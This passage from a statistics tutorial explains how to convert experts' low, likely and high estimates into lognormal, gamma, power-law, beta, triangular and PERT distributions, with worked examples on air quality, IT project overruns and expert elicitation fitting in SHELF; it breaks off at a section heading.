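The median is e^μ, or 28.3, the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or 29.3, and the mode is e^(μ − σ²), or 26.3. They differ because equal steps on the logarithmic scale are unequal steps in index points. The 90th percentile is 11.7 points above the median and the 10th is 8.3 points below it, which pulls the mean above the median.

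The *Log-normal distribution* page of Analytica's manual describes the shape as symmetric by ratio and measures its spread by the geometric standard deviation, e^σ, which is 1.31 here. The index has about a 16% chance of falling below 28.3 / 1.31 and the same chance of exceeding 28.3 × 1.31.

A lognormal can't have 20, 30 and 40 as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It has only two parameters, and the ratio of its 90th percentile to its median always equals the ratio of its median to its 10th percentile. An analyst who wants to keep 30 as the median has to change at least one of the other two percentiles.

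| What the analyst keeps | Median | 80% range | Chance above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 28.3 | 20 to 40 | 1.8% |
| 30 and 40 | 30 | 22.5 to 40 | 1.1% |
| 30 and 20 | 30 | 20 to 45 | 5.3% |
| 30, and a top end twice the bottom | 30 | 21.2 to 42.4 | 2.9% |

The last row follows the method in Vivarium Research, a set of modelling notes for health simulations. This method keeps the stated median and the ratio between the ends, but lets both ends shift. The first row is the better choice for the air quality forecast, since 28.3 is still "around 30". If the forecaster insists on all three numbers, a normal curve fits them exactly. A much larger mismatch, such as "1 to 100, most likely 50", rules out the lognormal.

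### Phrases that suit a lognormal

People who say "within a factor of two", "half that or double" or "give or take an order of magnitude" are stating ratios, so a lognormal matches their words. If "30, within a factor of two" is read as an 80% range from 15 to 60, the lognormal has a median of 30, a mean of 34.7 and a σ of 0.541.

The ends of the range "10 to 100" are a factor of ten apart, even though it isn't stated as a ratio, and few people who give that range think 55 is the most natural middle. If 10 and 100 are the 10th and 90th percentiles, a normal distribution has a median of 55 and puts 5.9% of its probability below zero, while a lognormal has a median of 31.6.

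Some phrases state only a best guess and a bad case: "about 30, but it could be 90". If "could" marks the 95th percentile, Analytica gives a formula for the geometric standard deviation:

(90/30)^0.608 = 1.95

The exponent is 1/1.645 because a normal distribution's 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. The 80% range is 12.7 to 70.6. The forecaster never mentioned a low end, so it's worth asking them whether 13 sounds about right.

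"Plus or minus 10" describes an additive range, which doesn't itself suggest a lognormal, so the reason to use one for the air quality forecast is how pollution behaves.

### Median and mean when the range is wide

For 20 to 40, the mean and median are only a point apart, but the gap grows quickly as the range widens. Suppose someone gives "$1 to $100" as a 90% range for the cost of a repair. The median is $10, the square root of 1 × 100. The σ is ln(100)/3.290, or 1.40, so the mean is 10 × e^0.98, or $26.60. The cost has only a 24% chance of exceeding the mean.

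Most of that gap comes from costs the forecaster hardly thought about. The 5% of the probability above 100 dollars supplies 40% of the mean. If some rule capped the cost at 100, the mean would drop to 20.9 and the median wouldn't move. The mean also depends heavily on how much probability the range holds:

| "1 to 100" read as | σ | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 1.80 | 10 | 50.2 |
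| 90% range | 1.40 | 10 | 26.6 |
| 95% range | 1.17 | 10 | 19.9 |

So the analyst should decide which figure the user needs before quoting one. An even-odds guess for a single repair calls for the median. A budget for 20 such repairs calls for the mean, because the expected total is about 533 dollars, not 200. An analyst who quotes the mean should also quote the assumed percentage, since it can matter more than everything else about the fit.

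### What Squiggle and Guesstimate do with a range

Two tools for rough estimates turn a typed range into a distribution, and both make the lognormal easy to choose. In Squiggle, a small programming language for calculating with uncertain numbers, `20 to 40` is shorthand for a lognormal with 20 as the 5th percentile and 40 as the 95th (Squiggle, *Dist*). Because this is a 90% range, the 80% range is narrower, 21.6 to 37.1. The chance of an index above 50 is 0.3%, about a fifth of the chance under the standard reading, which takes 20 and 40 as the 10th and 90th percentiles. To get the standard reading, the analyst types `lognormal({p10: 20, p90: 40})`.

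Guesstimate works like a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges. According to its *Input Types*, "low to high" can describe a normal, lognormal or uniform (flat) distribution. The range covers 90% of the probability if the distribution is normal or lognormal, and all possible values if it is uniform. Switching from lognormal to uniform therefore changes what the two numbers mean as well as the shape.

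Squiggle's "to" does not accept a range with a zero or negative end, and Guesstimate fits a lognormal only when both ends are positive. For a company's profit, which could be a loss, the analyst has to choose a normal instead. If a quantity's minimum isn't zero, the analyst can shift the whole lognormal curve, and Analytica gives formulas for estimating the shift from past data.

When the low end is zero, the choice of a small positive number to replace it matters far more than it seems to. As 90% ranges, "1 to 100", "0.1 to 100" and "0.01 to 100" have medians of 10, 3.2 and 1, and means of 26.6, 28.7 and 50.4. Lowering the bottom of the range from 1 to 0.01 therefore nearly doubles the mean. A forecaster who says "0 to 100" usually means that a very small result is possible, so the analyst should ask what a low but unsurprising result would be.

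### Two common mistakes

The commonest mistake is to enter an ordinary mean and standard deviation where the software expects μ and σ. Entering 30 and 10 gives a median of about 11 trillion, which anyone would notice. Small numbers are more dangerous. "About 3, give or take 1" entered as μ = 3 and σ = 1 gives a median of 20 and a mean of 33, and neither looks absurd inside a longer calculation. Someone who knows the ordinary mean m and standard deviation s can convert them:

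σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

For 3 and 1, this gives σ = 0.325 and μ = 1.046.

The manuals don't always prevent the mistake. *The log-normal distribution*, a help page for the distributional package in the statistics language R, describes μ as the mean of the distribution and then as the mean of the associated normal. The Berkeley course text, *Common Probability Distributions*, calls σ the variance of log(X), although its formula needs the standard deviation. An analyst who followed that description and entered the variance, 0.073, as σ would narrow the 80% range from 20–40 to 25.8–31.1.

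The same two numbers also mean different things in different tools. Guesstimate's function list, *Distributions*, gives the arguments of `=lognormal` as μ and σ. Older documentation for Squiggle uses the same order and describes a separate function for the ordinary mean and standard deviation. In Analytica, the arguments are the median and the geometric standard deviation, so entering 3 and 1 produces exactly 3 with no uncertainty. Analytica recommends naming the parameters, which avoids the problem.

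The other mistake is to use a lognormal for a quantity near a ceiling. Suppose a forecaster expects turnout at a club's vote to be "60% to 90%". A lognormal with those values as its 10th and 90th percentiles gives a 2.6% chance of turnout above 100%. Its long tail is also on the high side, although turnout has more room to fall below the forecast than to exceed it. One remedy is to fit the lognormal to the share of members who don't vote, which is 10% to 40%. The median of that share is 20%, so the median turnout is 80%, and the long tail is now on the low side of turnout. This works when the quantity is close to one limit and far from the other. A beta distribution stays within both limits.

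### A lighter right tail: the gamma distribution

The density of the gamma, the other usual choice for a quantity with a floor at zero and no ceiling, is proportional to

x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ)

where k is the shape and θ the scale. Its mean is kθ and its standard deviation is θ√k. Guesstimate describes it as a generalisation of a sum of exponential variables, such as the total wait for several random events in a row.

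No simple formula gives the gamma's k and θ from two percentiles, so software has to find them numerically. For the standard reading, k is about 14.0 and θ about 2.11. The median is 28.9 and the mean 29.6, both slightly closer to the forecaster's 30 than the lognormal's. The chance of an index above 50 is 1.2%, between the normal's 0.5% and the lognormal's 1.8%. The gamma's tail eventually falls by a constant factor with each further 10 points, as the logistic's does, and the chance of an index above 100 is about three in a billion, compared with 1.5 in a million for the lognormal.

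For wide ranges, the gamma and lognormal differ even in the middle. A gamma with 1 and 100 as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a median of 20 and a mean of 31, compared with 10 and 26.6 for the lognormal. The forecaster's best guess can help decide between them. "1 to 100, probably about 10" points to a lognormal, and "probably about 20" to a gamma. When the best guess doesn't settle it, the choice depends on whether a result several times larger than the top of the range is believable. If it isn't, the gamma is safer.

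### A heavier right tail: power laws

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, write the density of a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, as

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) × (x/x_min)^(−α)

for values above a minimum, x_min. The density would grow without limit near zero, so the curve needs that minimum, and in practice it usually describes only the tail. The chance of exceeding x is (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1)). Many writers use the exponent in that second formula, α − 1, and call it the tail index. Some of them also use the letter α for it, so a reader has to check which is meant.

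Under a power law, each doubling of x multiplies the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, while under a lognormal that factor shrinks with each doubling. Clauset and colleagues estimated a power-law exponent α of 2.37 for American cities of more than about 52,000 people, which gives a tail index of 1.37. On that curve, 39% of these cities have more than twice the minimum population, and 39% of those have more than four times the minimum.

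If the tail index is 1, values between 200 and 400 are half as likely as those between 100 and 200 but twice as large, so the two ranges add the same amount to the mean. Every further doubling adds that amount again, so the mean is infinite. The mean is finite only if the tail index is above 1 (α above 2), and the variance only if it is above 2 (α above 3). When the mean is infinite, any sample still has a finite average, but that average tends to keep rising as the sample grows, and a single new case can change it a lot.

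Telling a power law from a lognormal is hard. People often plot the data with both axes logarithmic and look for a straight line, but Clauset and colleagues warn that other distributions produce nearly straight lines too. They tested 24 data sets that people had suggested follow power laws, such as wars, surnames and wildfires. They ruled out a power law for seven, including wildfire sizes. Only word frequencies in English text gave truly convincing support for a power law. The lognormal remained possible for every data set except the sizes of files downloaded from the web. City populations were consistent with both distributions.

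*Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) reports that a lognormal can look like a power law over a wide range of sample sizes, so more data helps less than one might hope in telling them apart. When statistical tests can't distinguish the two, Clauset and colleagues recommend looking at what causes the quantity. The choice matters because two curves that match across all the observed data can give vastly different probabilities for events larger than any yet seen.

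### The case of IT project costs

The costs of computer projects are among the best-documented examples. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 projects, using records from companies and, through freedom of information requests, from US government agencies. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8. The largest ratio, 280, came from a workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

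The best-fitting power law covered projects that cost at least twice their estimate and had an α of 2.3, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. On this curve, about 12% of those projects cost more than ten times their estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests rejected the lognormal but not the power law, and their direct comparison on all projects over budget also favoured the power law.

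The evidence for a heavy tail is strong, but the evidence against a lognormal is weaker than those results suggest. The lognormal that failed the goodness-of-fit tests covered only projects that came in at more than ten times their estimate. When the researchers refitted it to resampled data, its μ averaged −12 with a standard deviation of 17, so the data barely determined the curve. They also cite Little's earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, where schedule overruns looked lognormal.

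Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the power law arises because components of an IT system depend on each other, so trouble in one spreads. They simulated projects with 300 components, gave one component a random overrun, and passed it on to every component that depended on it. The simulated overruns fitted a power law with a p-value of 0.07, where a low value means a poor fit. They accepted the fit, but Clauset and colleagues' rule is to reject a power law when the p-value is 0.1 or below. The simulation also had one component with 75 dependents and was designed to allow overruns of up to 280 units, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

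*Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports lognormal delays for individual activities, and suggests that a heavy tail across projects may appear only because researchers pool projects with different properties. Pooling normal distributions with different standard deviations can produce a Student's t in the same way. Flyvbjerg and colleagues checked for this effect by splitting their projects by size, type, duration and source, and found no significant differences between the tails, which counts against the simplest versions of this explanation.

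They claim that the average IT overrun "does not exist". This rests on the far tail, where they found an α below 2 when they started the curve anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. Only about 100 projects lie that far out. Clauset and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.1 for an α near 2 estimated from 100 cases, so a value just below 2 is hard to distinguish from one just above it.

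The newest figures leave the same doubt about whether the mean is infinite. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare 11,011 projects of 23 types. Their 5,360 IT projects cost 1.73 times the estimate on average, and 18% cost more than 1.5 times the estimate. The tail index is 2.63 for solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines together. For the other 19 types, including IT, it is 0.97, which they interpret as an infinite mean. But 0.97 is very close to 1, the dividing line between a finite and an infinite mean, and the figure pools projects as different as roads and Olympic Games. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), like several other surveys, repeats the IT result alongside deaths in earthquakes and pandemics. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) has a similar list, with the caveat that nobody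 can be sure any real data set comes from a distribution with an infinite mean.

A forecaster can use this evidence without settling the argument. Suppose a project has a cost estimate of 1 million dollars, and its manager gives 0.8 to 2 million as an 80% range. A lognormal with those values as its 10th and 90th percentiles has a mean of 1.35 million and makes a cost above 10 million practically impossible. The forecaster can keep the lognormal up to 2 million and replace the top 10% of the probability with a power law with a tail index of 1.3. The manager's range stays the same, but the chance of a cost above 10 million becomes 1.2%, and the mean rises to 1.98 million.

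Companies also cancel projects that become too expensive. The 2022 data leave out cancelled projects, so they don't show the cost at which this usually happens. If the company would cancel at 20 million, the mean is 1.64 million with a tail index of 1.3 and 1.79 million with 0.97. Without a spending limit, the first mean would be finite and the second infinite. With the limit, they differ by about 9%, much less than either differs from the mean of the plain lognormal.

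## Beta, triangular and PERT distributions for quantities with fixed limits

Some quantities have both a minimum and a maximum. A percentage cannot exceed 100, and a repair covered by a fixed-price contract cannot cost the customer more than the agreed price. Distributions with limits at both ends suit these quantities if the limits are real.

### Shares and the beta distribution

Suppose a forecaster says that the air quality index will exceed 50 on "around 30%, plus or minus 10 points" of the days next year. The density of the beta, for shares x from 0 to 1, is

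p(x) = x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β set the shape and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean m is α/(α + β), and the variance s² is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). Rearranging the variance gives a recipe for anyone who knows the mean and standard deviation:

α + β = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

Multiplying this total by m gives α, and subtracting α from the total gives β. Under the standard reading, the standard deviation is 7.8 points, or 0.078, so the total is 0.21/0.0061 − 1, or about 33.5, which makes α about 10 and β about 23.4. The resulting distribution has a median of 29.6% and an 80% range of 20.2% to 40.3%, almost exactly what the forecaster said. It gives a 0.9% chance that more than half the days will pass 50, compared with 0.5% for a normal distribution.

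The two parameters can also be read as counts. With α and β both equal to 1, the beta is flat, which describes someone with no idea what the share is. Each observed day above 50 then adds 1 to α, and each day at or below 50 adds 1 to β. A forecaster with a Beta(10, 23.4) is therefore about as well informed as someone who started with no opinion and then saw 31 days, nine of them above 50. A margin of 10 points looks wide for a forecaster with a full year of records, because 365 independent days would reduce it to about 3. The wider margin may still be justified, because bad days come in runs and a year of readings therefore contains much less information than 365 independent days. Next year's weather may also differ from last year's.

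### Shares close to zero

The beta differs more from the normal when the share is near a limit. For "around 3%, give or take 2", with 1% and 5% as the 10th and 90th percentiles, the recipe gives α = 3.6 and β = 115. The curve has a longer tail on the right, with its peak at 2.2%, its median at 2.7% and its mean at 3%. Its 80% range is 1.2% to 5.1%, so the low end is slightly too high. Software can find the parameters that match 1% and 5% exactly, which are about α = 2.8 and β = 98.

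The logit-normal distribution is an alternative. The logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), can take any value, so an analyst can give it a normal distribution and convert back to x. The log-odds of 1% and 5% are −4.60 and −2.94, so the recipe for the normal gives a mean of −3.77 and a standard deviation of 0.64. The table compares the results.

| Distribution for "around 3%, give or take 2" | Median | Chance below zero | Chance above 8% |
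|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Beta, from the recipe | 2.7% | none | 0.8% |
| Beta, fitted to 1% and 5% | 2.5% | none | 0.9% |
| Logit-normal, fitted to 1% and 5% | 2.3% | none | 2.0% |

For "around 30%", the beta and the logit-normal are nearly the same, and the logit-normal gives a 1.0% chance of a share above 50%. They differ more near zero, where the odds of a small share almost equal the share, so the logit-normal behaves like a lognormal, while the beta behaves like a gamma. An analyst can choose between them in the same way as between a lognormal and a gamma.

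The recipe can go wrong when the margin is larger than the estimate. For "around 1%, give or take 2" it gives an α of 0.4, and whenever α is below 1 the density rises without limit as the quantity approaches zero. Half of the probability lies below 0.4%, which few people who say "around 1%" would accept. A better method is to ask the forecaster for a low but unsurprising value and fit the beta to percentiles.

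Conditional beta distributions can handle several shares that must add up to 100%. The analyst gives the first share a beta, then gives the second share a beta as a fraction of whatever the first leaves over, and so on, so the total can never pass 100%. Graziadio and Wilson (2020), in *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations*, used this method to study a home urine test for people with a chronic lung disease. A patient who suspects a flare-up could treat it at home, see a family doctor or go to hospital, and the probabilities of these actions must sum to one. They asked two experts for these probabilities and their lower and upper 5% points. The air quality forecaster could likewise put a beta on the share of days above 50 and another on the fraction of those days that also pass 100.

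### A lowest, a likeliest and a highest value

For other quantities, people often give a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. The triangular distribution has a density that rises in a straight line from zero at a to a peak of 2/(b − a) at m, then falls in a straight line to zero at b. The distribution's mean is (a + m + b)/3.

The PERT distribution uses the same three numbers to draw a smooth curve. It is a beta stretched to run from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, with

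α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)

The mean is then (a + 4m + b)/6, so the most likely value has four times the weight of either limit. For a = 20, m = 30 and b = 40, both parameters are 3 and the standard deviation is 3.8, which is close to the triangular's 4.1 and less than half the 7.8 from the standard reading.

The triangular and the PERT are hard to tell apart for a symmetric estimate, but not for a lopsided one. Suppose someone says the index will be "at least 20, most likely 30, at most 90":

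| Distribution for 20, 30 and 90 | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 46.7 | 15.5 | 21% |
| PERT | 38.3 | 11.6 | 5% |

The triangular distribution falls in a straight line from its peak, which leaves a lot of probability in the upper half of the range. The PERT concentrates more probability around the most likely value and leaves very little near 90. The three numbers don't determine which shape is right, so the analyst should ask the forecaster how likely an index above 60 is.

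### Where the PERT formula came from

PERT originally stood for Program Evaluation Research Task, a US Navy project that began in January 1958 to track the Fleet Ballistic Missile programme. Engineers gave an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic time for each step, and a computer combined the estimates to find which delays would hold up the missile. The project's first report, the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), explains that the team derived its formula by assuming that each time followed a beta distribution, with its ends at the optimistic and pessimistic times and its peak at the likely one. They also assumed a standard deviation of one-sixth of the range, a rough rule for single-peaked curves.

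Under these assumptions, finding the mean requires solving a cubic equation, which was slow work for thousands of steps. The team solved it for a few positions of the likely time and found that the answers lay close to the straight line (a + 4m + b)/6. If the likely time is a quarter of the way from the optimistic to the pessimistic time, the exact mean is 32.3% of the way and the formula gives 33.3%. The largest error, about 4% of the range, occurs when the likely and optimistic times are equal.

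The report acknowledges that these assumptions had little basis, describing the choice of the beta as "dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking". The team also wondered whether the likely time deserved a different weight, and planned to make the weight adjustable in the computer program. After a journal article made the method public in 1959, analysts most often asked where the statements about the distribution came from. Clark (1962), a coauthor of the article, addressed this question in a letter to *Operations Research*, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*.

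Today's PERT distribution keeps the formula for the mean but drops the rule for the standard deviation, because a beta usually can't satisfy both. *The Parameters of the Classical PERT*, by Herrerías Pleguezuelo, García Pérez and Cruz Rambaud, shows that with a weight of 4 the formula and the rule agree only when the likeliest value is about 15% of the way in from either end. For a symmetric estimate such as 20, 30 and 40, the rule gives a standard deviation of 3.3, and the weight would have to be 6 to match it.

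The PERT mean's weight of 4 on the most likely value also depends on using a beta distribution. A beta has that weight when its standard deviation is one-sixth of the range and its kurtosis equals the normal's. *The two-sided power distribution for the treatment of the uncertainty in PERT* (García Pérez, Cruz Rambaud and García García, 2005) applies the same two conditions to a family that includes the flat, triangular and more sharply peaked distributions, and finds a weight of about 2. For a minimum of 20, a most likely value of 30 and a maximum of 90, this gives a mean of 42.4, about halfway between the PERT and triangular means.

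In practice, small changes to the weight may not matter much. Herrerías Pleguezuelo and colleagues describe a Madrid court case in which experts estimated a company's lost profits at 4.2% of sales at the lowest, 4.4% most likely and 6.4% at the highest. Three versions of the PERT calculation with different weights gave totals between 667 and 680 million pesetas, a difference of 2%. A triangular distribution would have given a total more than 6% above the PERT figure.

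### Tests of the formula

*An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (MacCrimmon and Ryavec, 1964) considered three possible sources of error for a single step: the choice of a beta distribution, the approximations for the mean and standard deviation, and imprecise estimates of the three times.

Later work improved the approximations. Farnum and Stanton (1987), in *Some Results Concerning the Estimation of Beta Distribution Parameters in PERT*, found theoretical support for the formula for the mean when the most likely value lies within a certain part of the range, and suggested a refinement for values outside it. Keefer and Verdini (1993), in *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters*, offered replacement formulas that also use three points from the distribution. When the inputs are accurate, these are several orders of magnitude closer to the true mean and variance of a beta.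 Their more important advantage in an interview is that people can judge the points they use more reliably than the ones PERT asks for. The accuracy result assumes that the quantity follows a beta, and a 1975 note, *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT*, had already reported the objection that there is no prior reason to think so.

Records of real projects are evidence against using the beta for task times. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) analyze several sets of such records. PERT's beta can be a good approximation only when the standard deviation divided by the mean is at most 0.66, and 80% of the cases they tested were above that. The median ratio was about 1 and the highest was above 2. A lognormal was statistically plausible in every case, sometimes after a correction for early finishes reported as on time.

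Bad inputs can distort a forecast as much as the wrong distribution can. For one family of nine projects, Trietsch and Baker calculated the deadlines that PERT's approach would have set for a 90% chance of finishing on time, and eight of the projects would have missed them. The calculation used lognormal distributions throughout, so the beta distribution didn't cause the misses. The main cause was that the original estimates were consistently too optimistic.

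### When the limits aren't limits

The main fault of the triangular and PERT distributions is that they give no probability to values outside the limits a and b, while the people who supply those limits seldom mean that such values are impossible. Someone who says the index will be 40 at the highest is usually thinking of a fairly bad but ordinary day.

The Navy's engineers had the same difficulty. The 1958 report describes the "pessimistic" time as less clear than the team would like and defines it as a time that one in a hundred similar activities might need. The definition excludes "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes. The interviewer therefore asked for roughly a 99th percentile, assuming nothing extraordinary happened, but the calculations treated the answer as an absolute maximum.

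The usual fix is to treat the stated ends as percentiles and let the curve extend past them. GoldSim, a simulation program, offers this as a checkbox. According to its help page *Triangular Distribution*, users can define the triangle by its minimum and maximum or by its 10th and 90th percentiles. The program also offers a triangle on a logarithmic scale, for quantities uncertain by orders of magnitude. The table shows how treating the ends as percentiles changes the air quality forecast.

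| Distribution | Where the curve ends | 80% range | Chance above 45 | Chance above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, 20 and 40 as limits | 20 and 40 | 24.5 to 35.5 | zero | zero |
| PERT, 20 and 40 as limits | 20 and 40 | 24.9 to 35.1 | zero | zero |
| Triangular, 20 and 40 as percentiles | 11.9 and 48.1 | 20 to 40 | 1.5% | zero |
| PERT, 20 and 40 as percentiles | 10.3 and 49.7 | 20 to 40 | 1.4% | zero |
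| Logarithmic triangular, 20 and 40 as percentiles | 15.1 and 52.9 | 20 to 40 | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Normal | none | 20 to 40 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Lognormal | zero | 20 to 40 | 4.3% | 1.8% |

The repair roughly doubles the standard deviation, to 7.4 for the triangular and 7.5 for the PERT, which brings both close to the normal's 7.8. It moves the limits outwards but doesn't remove them. The repaired PERT still makes an index above 50 impossible because it stops at 49.7, a limit with no physical basis in the atmosphere.

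To find out whether a limit is real, the analyst can ask the forecaster what would stop the quantity from going further. "There are only 30 days in the month" and "the contract caps the price" describe real limits. "I've never seen it that high" doesn't, so that forecast needs a distribution with no upper limit. For a quantity with one real limit and one soft one, such as the length of a task that can't take less than two days, a lognormal shifted to start at two days sets the minimum without imposing a maximum.

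### The coral-reef species study

The best evidence for using a stretched beta on experts' numbers comes from a species count that is still incomplete. O'Leary, Low-Choy and colleagues (2015), in *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments*, used interviews with taxonomists about how many coral-reef species belong to Malacostraca, the largest class of crustaceans. For each part of the total, the expert first gave a minimum and a maximum that almost certainly contained the number, then a narrower, more realistic range with a stated confidence, and finally a best guess.

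About 63% of the estimates were fairly symmetric. In 20%, the best guess equaled the low end of the realistic range. This can happen when the published count of known species serves as both the best guess and the lowest plausible number. Few distribution families fit well when the peak is at the edge of the range.

O'Leary and colleagues fitted each estimate with a scaled beta and with the closest of a normal, a lognormal, and a lognormal flipped so that its long tail is on the left. They measured the error as the typical gap between the expert's three numbers and the corresponding numbers from each curve.

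| Expert's low end, best guess and high end | Closest other curve | Its error | Scaled beta's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 450 | Lognormal | 26.1 | almost zero |
| 50, 75, 105 | Normal | 2.0 | below 0.001 |
| 240, 343, 375 | Flipped lognormal | 10.2 | below 0.001 |

They then kept the realistic range at 100 to 200 and moved the best guess from 100 to 200 in steps of 1. The scaled beta's error stayed below 0.5 throughout. The normal matched the best guess and both ends of the range only when the best guess was near 150, and the lognormal only when the best guess was near 130.

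The choice had a moderate effect on the total for the whole class. With scaled betas, the most likely number of species was 18,877, with a 95% range of 11,564 to 39,384. With the other three curves, it was 19,925, with a range of 12,882 to 35,134. The range from the scaled betas is 25% wider, mostly because its upper end is higher.

These errors measure how well a curve matches what the expert said. Nobody knows the true number of species, so the study can't show which curve gives better forecasts. The comparison also favours the scaled beta, because it uses the expert's minimum and maximum to set its ends, while the other curves use only the best guess and the realistic range.

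The near-perfect score in the first row is puzzling. Under the study's scaling rule, that curve runs from 250 to 600. Any single-peaked beta on that scale with its peak at 300 has more than 14% of its probability below 300, but an 80% range with equal tails leaves only 10% there. O'Leary and colleagues' algorithm treats a best guess at the edge of the range as a special case, which may explain the reported match.

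Their scaling rule also has the usual fault of hard limits. In the third row, the expert gave an absolute minimum of 100 and maximum of 450, but the fitted curve runs only from 118.5 to 428.5. It therefore excludes values that the expert deliberately allowed.

### Beta and PERT distributions in a model of AI risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI could add to the harm from cyberattacks. They asked experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They fit a beta from 0 to 1 to probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker completes one step of an attack, and a PERT to quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

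They give several reasons for the choice. The beta suits yes-or-no events because it can be updated by counting successes and failures. It can be strongly skewed in either direction, and its limits rule out impossible values. Experts also tend to report the most likely value rather than the mean or median, and both families can use it directly.

These are good reasons for probabilities, because 0 and 1 are real limits. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that quantities have no natural limits. They avoid the worst of the problem by fitting the PERT's ends to the experts' ranges instead of treating the lowest and highest plausible values as absolute. But the fitted curve still has a maximum. If an expert's 80% range for the damage from one attack were 20 to 40 million dollars, with 30 million most likely, the PERT would make damage of 50 million impossible. Losses from cyberattacks could well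 have a long right tail, as IT project costs do, and in that case a lognormal would be the safer choice.

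## Fitting the distribution and checking it with the forecaster

Suppose the air quality forecaster gives 20, 30 and 45 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. No normal curve fits all three, because a normal curve is symmetric and here the 90th percentile is 15 points above the median while the 10th is only 10 below. The analyst can either accept a normal curve that comes close or look for a family that fits better.

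The third number is still worth asking for. When Graziadio and Wilson fitted beta distributions to their experts' answers about the home urine test, the curves based on two answers had wider ranges than those based on three.

### Least squares on the probabilities

Many analysts use SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a set of templates and software for interviewing experts. RDocumentation's *fitdist*, the manual page for its fitting function, describes the method as least squares on the cumulative probabilities. For each family, the program searches for the parameters that minimise

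Σ (F(xᵢ) − pᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a value the forecaster stated, pᵢ is its stated cumulative probability, and F(xᵢ) is its cumulative probability under the fitted curve.

The best-fitting normal distribution for 20, 30 and 45 has a mean of 30.7 and a standard deviation of 9.5. It gives cumulative probabilities of 13.1%, 47.2% and 93.4% where the forecaster said 10%, 50% and 90%. Each probability is off by about 3 percentage points, but the errors in index points vary more. The curve's median is 0.7 points too high, and its 90th percentile, 42.8, is 2.2 points too low. Far from the centre, a large change in value makes only a small change in probability, so the method allows larger errors in value there. An analyst who cares most about high values can give the 45 extra weight.

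The families SHELF fits depend on the limits the forecaster gives. With no limits, it fits a normal, a Student's t and a skew-normal, which is a normal curve with a third parameter that makes it lean to one side. With a lower limit, it also fits a gamma, a lognormal and a log-t, whose logarithm follows a t distribution. With an upper limit, it adds mirror images of those three, with the long tail on the left, and with both limits it adds a beta. It reports the family with the smallest sum of squared errors as the best fit. According to RDocumentation, with only three judgements the best fit is likely to be the skew-normal, because it has three parameters to match them.

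The air quality index has a lower limit of zero and no upper limit nearby, so six distribution families apply. SHELF's t distributions have 3 degrees of freedom by default.

| Family fitted to 20, 30 and 45 | Sum of squared errors | Chance above 50 | Chance above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0029 | 2.1% | practically zero |
| Student's t | 0.0019 | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Gamma | 0.0003 | 4.1% | practically zero |
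| Skew-normal | zero | 4.9% | practically zero |
| Lognormal | zero | 5.3% | 0.007% |
| Log-t | zero | 6.6% | 0.8% |

The lognormal and the log-t fit exactly because 30 is 1.5 times 20 and 45 is 1.5 times 30, so the three numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With three families tied at zero error, the program's choice would depend on how the computer rounds. The getting-started guide for SHELF has a similar tie. For an expert with a median of 30 and quartiles of 25 and 35, the errors of the normal and the skew-normal differ only in the 32nd decimal place.

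### What a small error leaves open

The lognormal and the log-t both match the forecaster's judgments exactly, but the probabilities they give for an index above 100 differ by a factor of more than 100. The log-t has an infinite mean, so it's useless to anyone who needs an average. SHELF's fitting function has a setting that excludes the log-t when choosing the best fit.

The disagreement arises because the method measures error only at the stated points. If the air quality forecaster had given a median of 30 and quartiles of 25 and 35, all three curves from Gosling's example (a normal, a t with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy) would have zero error. But the chance of an index above 50 would be 0.35% under the normal, 1.7% under the t and 7.8% under the Cauchy. Gosling adds that experts probably become less precise in the tails, where an extra judgement would help most. He thinks the tails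 often make little difference, but they can matter a lot if there are no data to correct them.

The SHELF guide has a similar example with imperfect fits. Two experts agree on 25%, 30% and 40% as the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of a candidate's share of the vote. At those three points, the probabilities from the ten families differ by less than 3 percentage points. But their 5th percentiles run from 2% to 20% of the vote, and their 95th percentiles from 49% to 64%. The guide names the log-t as the best fit, although the skew-normal is slightly closer by its own figures. It then suggests the beta anyway, because a share of the vote has limits at 0 and 100%. That is sensible, because the limits are real and the differences in error are tiny.

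The error can rule a family out, as it nearly does for the normal here, but it can't choose between families that all fit well. To choose between those, the analyst needs knowledge of the quantity or more answers from the forecaster.

### Showing the forecaster the fit

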